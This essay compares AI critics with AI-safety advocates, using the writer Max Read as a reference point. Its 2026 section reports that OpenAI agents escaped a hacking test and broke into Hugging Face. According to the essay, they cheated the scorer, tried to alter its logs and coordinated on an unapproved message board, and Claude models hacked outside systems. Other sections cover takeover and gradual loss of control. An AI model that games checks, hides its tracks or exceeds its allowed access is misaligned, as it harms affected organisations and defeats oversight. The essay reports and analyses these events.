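### Merchant and the Luddites

Brian Merchant thinks employers are using AI to cut wages and replace skilled workers, an argument that doesn't depend on the technology having limits. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), his history of the Luddites, he argues that the textile workers understood the machines well and objected to factory owners using them in the same way. In 2025 his newsletter, also called Blood in the Machine, began running "AI Killed My Job", a series of accounts by translators, artists and other workers.

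Better pay and job security in the trades that use AI most would count against Merchant. His evidence so far shows that the harm happens but not how common it is, because people who answer a call for stories about losing work to AI aren't typical workers. Some employers have been open about replacing workers with AI. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Other employers may blame AI for cuts they had already planned.

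Slok's charts don't necessarily weaken Merchant's case, because a manager may replace staff with AI on the promise of gains even if the company has seen none. Zitron describes an executive who has Claude Code mock up a prototype, shows it to an engineer who said the job couldn't be done, and then fires the engineer. Merchant's claim holds whether the software is good or bad, so it is useful in a labor dispute but hard to test as a forecast.

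Read is closest to Merchant. He recommended Merchant's work to CJR in 2025, and the following February he wrote that the coding agent he found "extremely cool" was also an opportunity for a certain kind of boss, who would ask why he still needed programmers. A commenter who works in technology compared this to a factory that goes from 1,000 workers to 100 robot minders, and added that nobody yet knows how to become one of the 100. But Merchant takes the workers' side and supports organized resistance, while Read, who calls himself a "professional assessor of vibes", writes more about how people talk about AI.

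### Bender and Hanna on the word "AI"

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and that it makes people credit software with a mind. They prefer to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They also argue that boosters, who promise that AI will solve our problems, and doomers, who fear that it will kill us, both feed the hype by treating AI as enormously powerful. Meanwhile, they say, people pay less attention to underpaid data workers and to faulty software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits.

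Their point about the label is partly a matter of definition, so no test score can refute it. It is good practical advice to ask what a particular product automates, because a buyer learns nothing about a system that grades essays from one that detects tuberculosis. Their view of LLMs is easier to test. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. When a bear attacks one of the people, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has only learned patterns in words.

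Chatbots now answer questions like that easily. Bender could reply that chatbots have read a lot about bears, while the octopus had read only one conversation. That reply works less well for new mathematics, since nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. "Text extruding machine" may still describe how an LLM produces its output, but it is a poor basis for judging the output's value.

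Read agrees that the label is loose and has described "A.I." as a term for a bundle of technologies, but he still uses both the term and the tools. He thinks opinion is settling on the view that LLMs are "intelligent" in a functional sense but not conscious. Bender and Hanna recommend refusing the products and ridiculing the claims made for them. Read expects familiarity to do much to weaken those claims, as people who have used LLMs see budgets, institutions and inertia get in the way of the wilder hopes and fears.

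The users who grieved for GPT-4o are a reason to doubt that familiarity makes all AI seem ordinary. It probably does for a coding tool or a transcription service, but a chatbot that remembers a lonely person's troubles and flatters him every evening may seem less ordinary the longer he uses it.

### Who is waiting for a reckoning

| Critic | Main claim | What would count against it | Does it depend on a day of exposure? |
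|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron | AI is a bubble and the models have little left to gain | Lasting profits; better models, which have arrived | The financial claim does |
| Marcus | LLMs alone won't become reliable general intelligence | An LLM that does his listed tasks without rule-based help | No |
| Merchant | Employers use machines against workers | Better pay and security where AI spreads | No |
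| Bender and Hanna | "AI" is a misleading label that helps to sell products | Evidence that LLMs understand what they write | No, though they call AI a con |

As Longreads put it, Zitron offers his readers the "promise of some great comeuppance" for the industry, though he also thinks bubbles are always destructive. A crash would prove him right about the money, but it wouldn't show that the technology is a sham. Luu pointed out that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, people would still have the models, and the main difference would be who got rich. Read's objection applies to anyone who expects a crash to settle both the financial and the technical question, but it isn't a reason to think a crash won't happen.

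The charge fits Marcus's manner better than his argument. He put "CONFIRMED" in the headline of a November 2024 post about diminishing returns from LLMs, which sounds as if he had been waiting to be proved right. But his view that LLMs need help from other programs could gain acceptance gradually, without anyone having to apologize. Bender and Hanna are closer to the child in the story, because they call AI a con and propose to expose it through ridicule. Most of their advice, though, is for everyday use, such as asking who benefits when an office buys a chatbot.

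The charge doesn't apply to Merchant at all. If everyone agreed that AI was a sham, some of the people in his series might get their jobs back. But he doesn't expect such agreement, and employers will have more use for AI as it improves.

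## Where Read parts from AI-safety advocates, and how his views were received

Like Merchant, AI-safety advocates worry more as AI improves, but their main fear is that people will lose control of it. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. Such a system might pursue goals nobody intended, and if it were capable enough, people might be unable to stop it or undo the damage. If it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

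Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strong version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who agrees with about half of the book, they argue that a superintelligent AI, one smarter than people at everything, could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost certainly want something that killed us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

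The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine doesn't hate anyone. It has goals, and people die if pursuing them uses up the oxygen or gives off enough heat. Companies train their models to behave well, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is different from making a model want what people want. The reviewer, a parent, found the first claim easy to believe, because five-year-olds who plot against adults lose by not knowing what gives them away, such as the superglue on their hands. The second claim was harder to judge. OpenAI has struggled to stop ChatGPT from flattering people, yet a chatbot will say every time that two and two make four. The reviewer finished the book still unsure whether companies could train an AI to have safe goals.

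The book also rests on two assumptions that it barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that only answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs is pointless. Lawfare's review also found the thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

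### A day or a slow loss

Read objects to treating AGI's arrival as a day that divides history in two. Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on something like that day, a point after which nobody can correct a mistake. The Argument's reviewer, who is far more frightened of AI than Read, thought the weakest part of their book was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

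This disagreement affects what governments should do. Yudkowsky thinks that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, the airline should ground it before calling the engineers. He and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Waiting for proof would be fatal if superintelligence could arrive overnight, but governments would have time to test and regulate if it took years and gave clear warnings. The case for an immediate ban is therefore weaker if Read is right that there is no threshold.

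But that wouldn't make AI safe, because people can also lose control slowly. A hospital might let software schedule its nurses, then order its drugs, then set its budget, saving money at each step. Ten years later, the managers who knew how to do these jobs would have retired, and switching the software off would kill patients. Nobody could say when the hospital lost control. Safety researchers call this process "gradual disempowerment" when it happens to a whole society. One issue of the newsletter Import AI summarized ten philosophical views of it, according to daily.dev.

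Deindustrialization, which Read offers as a precedent for AI, also had no single moment of catastrophe, but many factory towns never got their industry back. He could answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a slow process leaves many chances to intervene. The dispute would then be about whether anyone will take those chances, and Read's writing about bosses and investors gives little reason to expect it.

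### The system or the company

In *The Read Max A.I. Reading List* (2023), Read wrote that his biggest fear about AI was its concentration in private companies that were far too secretive about their models. When an open letter that spring called for a six-month pause in AI research, he recommended Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, in which they argued that the letter's "sci-fi" dangers distracted people from the real ones.

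Read explained the crisis at OpenAI that November in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. The company had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit, he wrote, supposedly so that safety would come before revenue. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, which soon took $1 billion from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered him a job, and about 90 percent of the staff demanded his return. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors were gone.

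Read thought Silicon Valley had tolerated concern about AI safety, including some ridiculous ideas, only as long as it cost nobody money, and that this concern lost out once it threatened investors' returns. His explanation fits the end of the crisis better than its start. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. But money clearly mattered in the end, since the board was opposing its biggest investor and a staff that owned part of the profit-making arm.

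Read added in a footnote that he wasn't endorsing the idea that any computer intelligence could threaten human existence. Even so, a safety advocate could use his account almost unchanged to argue that nobody should rely on a board to stop a dangerous project if investors and staff can reverse its decision in five days.

The two sides disagree about the remedy. If a government took over OpenAI, published its methods and kept the engineers at work, Read's biggest fear would be much reduced. Yudkowsky and Soares would be as frightened as before, because public employees would be training the same system in the same way.

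Read and safety advocates would also want different things from reporters. Read told CJR that journalists should keep some distance from people in the industry. He wanted a prominent believer in AI to explain why crypto had failed to change the world as promised, and why anyone should trust the same promise about AI. That was a good question in 2025, but it is about whether AI will matter, while safety advocates worry about what happens if it does.

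The Argument's reviewer agreed that executives talk about superintelligence to justify new investment, but thought the executives were sincere. The reviewer wrote that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons program, people wouldn't spend long discussing whether the company was overselling it. A reporter can doubt a company's date for superintelligence and still ask what the company is building and who could stop it.

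### Cults and arguments

Much of the concern about superintelligence came from the Rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason better. Read wrote about them at length in late January 2025, just after a border agent died in a shootout in Vermont with two people connected to the Zizians, a fringe group of radical vegans around a blogger known as Ziz.

Read asked why Rationalism had produced this group and several other cult-like ones. He first described the people who would enjoy LessWrong, the community's main forum. They are curious, want to improve themselves, change their minds when they meet a good argument and aren't afraid of weird conclusions. Read wrote that each of these qualities is good, but together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants company and is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". Such a person can't reject an argument just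 because it sounds nuts, and Read thought being able to do so was important for staying out of cults.

A list of virtues on a website is weak evidence about personality, and many graduate schools would publish a similar list. Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist, had better evidence in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay published by the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. For the essay, Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups. Brennan thought the community as a whole worked well, but counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some were harmless, while the Zizians had links to six violent deaths.

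Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs did more damage than threats or a leader's tricks. In Brennan's view, the Zizians became violent because they had adopted an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. At Leverage Research, an organization with a grand theory of psychology, researchers first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people. Some came to take the occult literally, and rival factions fought each other with rituals. The groups that went wrong tended to spend hours at a time analyzing their members' motives, while groups with practical goals, such as learning to program or launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better.

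Brennan and Read agree that following an argument wherever it leads can be dangerous. But Brennan better explains why most Rationalists never join a cult, since many people with the openness Read describes do ordinary work. Brennan also points to fear of AI. People who believe extinction is near, and that they lack the skills to prevent it, may join any project that seems able to help. Read likens the movement to Scientology and the Manson Family, and Brennan mentions other Bay Area groups that became obsessed with psychology, but neither shows that cults are more common among Rationalists than elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about.

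None of this settles whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a group can hold a belief for bad reasons, treat its members cruelly, and still be right. Read doesn't claim that the killings refute Yudkowsky. But he presents the belief in a coming superintelligence as the most famous example of Rationalists reasoning their way to conclusions that often seem ridiculous, and he doesn't examine the reasoning behind it.

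The sociology does affect how much weight agreement deserves. If a hundred people learned an argument from the same essays and talk mostly to one another, their agreement is worth little more than one person's. That is a good reason to check the argument independently, but it doesn't show it is wrong. Brennan notes that Rationalists were right about Covid while many others were still dismissing it, and that they were among the first to warn about AI.

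### The break-ins and the alarm of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reported that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the scoring worked. At least one agent recognized that another was doing something malicious and refused to take part.

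Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. In September it described a fourth case, from January, which its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. The models' instructions told them they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though without trying to hide it.

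The attack on Hugging Face is a real case of AI pursuing a goal that its makers didn't intend, and it required neither superintelligence nor the crossing of a threshold. The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence, because the models were doing the kind of hacking they had been asked to do, but against the wrong targets. None of the incidents came close to the irreversible harm that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

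The incidents also support Read's concern about companies. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to run these tests and failed to contain them. At least one critic objected to the strict terms OpenAI set for the outside investigators, which recalls Read's 2023 complaint about secrecy. The danger came from both the systems and the companies, so there is little reason to choose between the two explanations.

Public alarm rose sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He told the television host Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Silver had counted a single tweet about AI from Senator Sanders in January 2025, but around the time Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence.

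Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told Cooper not to worry about that. But he defended Coxon against false claims about his career, and distinguished what Coxon could know from what he was guessing. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could report what people there believed, but he had no special knowledge of whether humanity would survive. This distinction is more useful to reporters than Read's general advice to keep their distance, because it helps them decide which parts of an insider's warning to trust. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, were more dismissive, blaming the alarm on a subculture that believes it is building a machine god.

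In February Read had written that people were hearing less often about an existential singularity, and he was probably right at the time. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an interview with Soares published in March, began with the same observation, that people had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. But Read had also compared opinion to a pendulum that swings less widely each time, and September doesn't fit that pattern. This counts against his reading of the public mood but isn't evidence about the danger, since people can panic without good reason.

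Read left Substack for Patreon two months before the attack on Hugging Face. He may have discussed the break-ins or Coxon there, but no comments from him on either are known.

### Who took up Read's work

Read's newsletter had about 50,000 subscribers in January 2025, roughly 3,000 of them paying, but few other writers have discussed his views on AI at any length. The fullest discussion was in CJR, where Camille Bromley interviewed him as a guide to the hype cycle and asked whether journalists doubted AI because they didn't want it to replace them. Read answered that journalists had good reason to distrust technology companies, because venture capital's investments in digital media and the "pivot to video" had both left their business worse off.

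Other interviewers asked Read about Rationalists. He told subscribers in March 2025 that he had discussed the Zizians on Vox's podcast *Today, Explained*. Angry Planet's *The Cult of Rationalism in Silicon Valley*, an hour-long interview, also covered Yudkowsky and AGI. Mathew Ingram, in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*, called Read's essay "very helpful" and quoted its explanation, but added that plenty of other communities contain everything a cult needs. Doug Belshaw, in *How long before run-on sentences are preferred to em-dashes?*, praised a different post, unrelated to AI risk, as "insightful". In it, Read suggested that people choose AI prose in blind tests because they mistake it for human prose.

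Some readers who commented on his essays were more skeptical than he was. Under the February 2026 essay, someone who works in analytics at a technology company wrote that AI produced code quickly but hadn't sped up software engineering as a whole, and wondered whether the new agents would turn out to be a modestly better Excel. A reader of the Zizians essay suggested a cause that Read hadn't discussed. Many of the group's members were trans women, and people who have lost touch with family and friends may be more easily drawn to a group that offers support and housing. Brennan later made a similar point.

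No safety writer is known to have answered Read directly. Brennan took up the same question about cults, but not in reply to him. Newton's column and Riley's reply, *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism*, came out before Read joined the dispute. The Argument's reviewer addressed skeptics as a group, and told those who think doom is impossible that the evidence isn't on their side. That doesn't quite apply to Read, who declined to endorse the idea of existential risk but didn't argue that it was impossible.

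He may also have given safety writers little to respond to. His doubts about superintelligence appear mostly in asides and footnotes, and in his last weeks on Substack he wrote more about thrillers than about AI.
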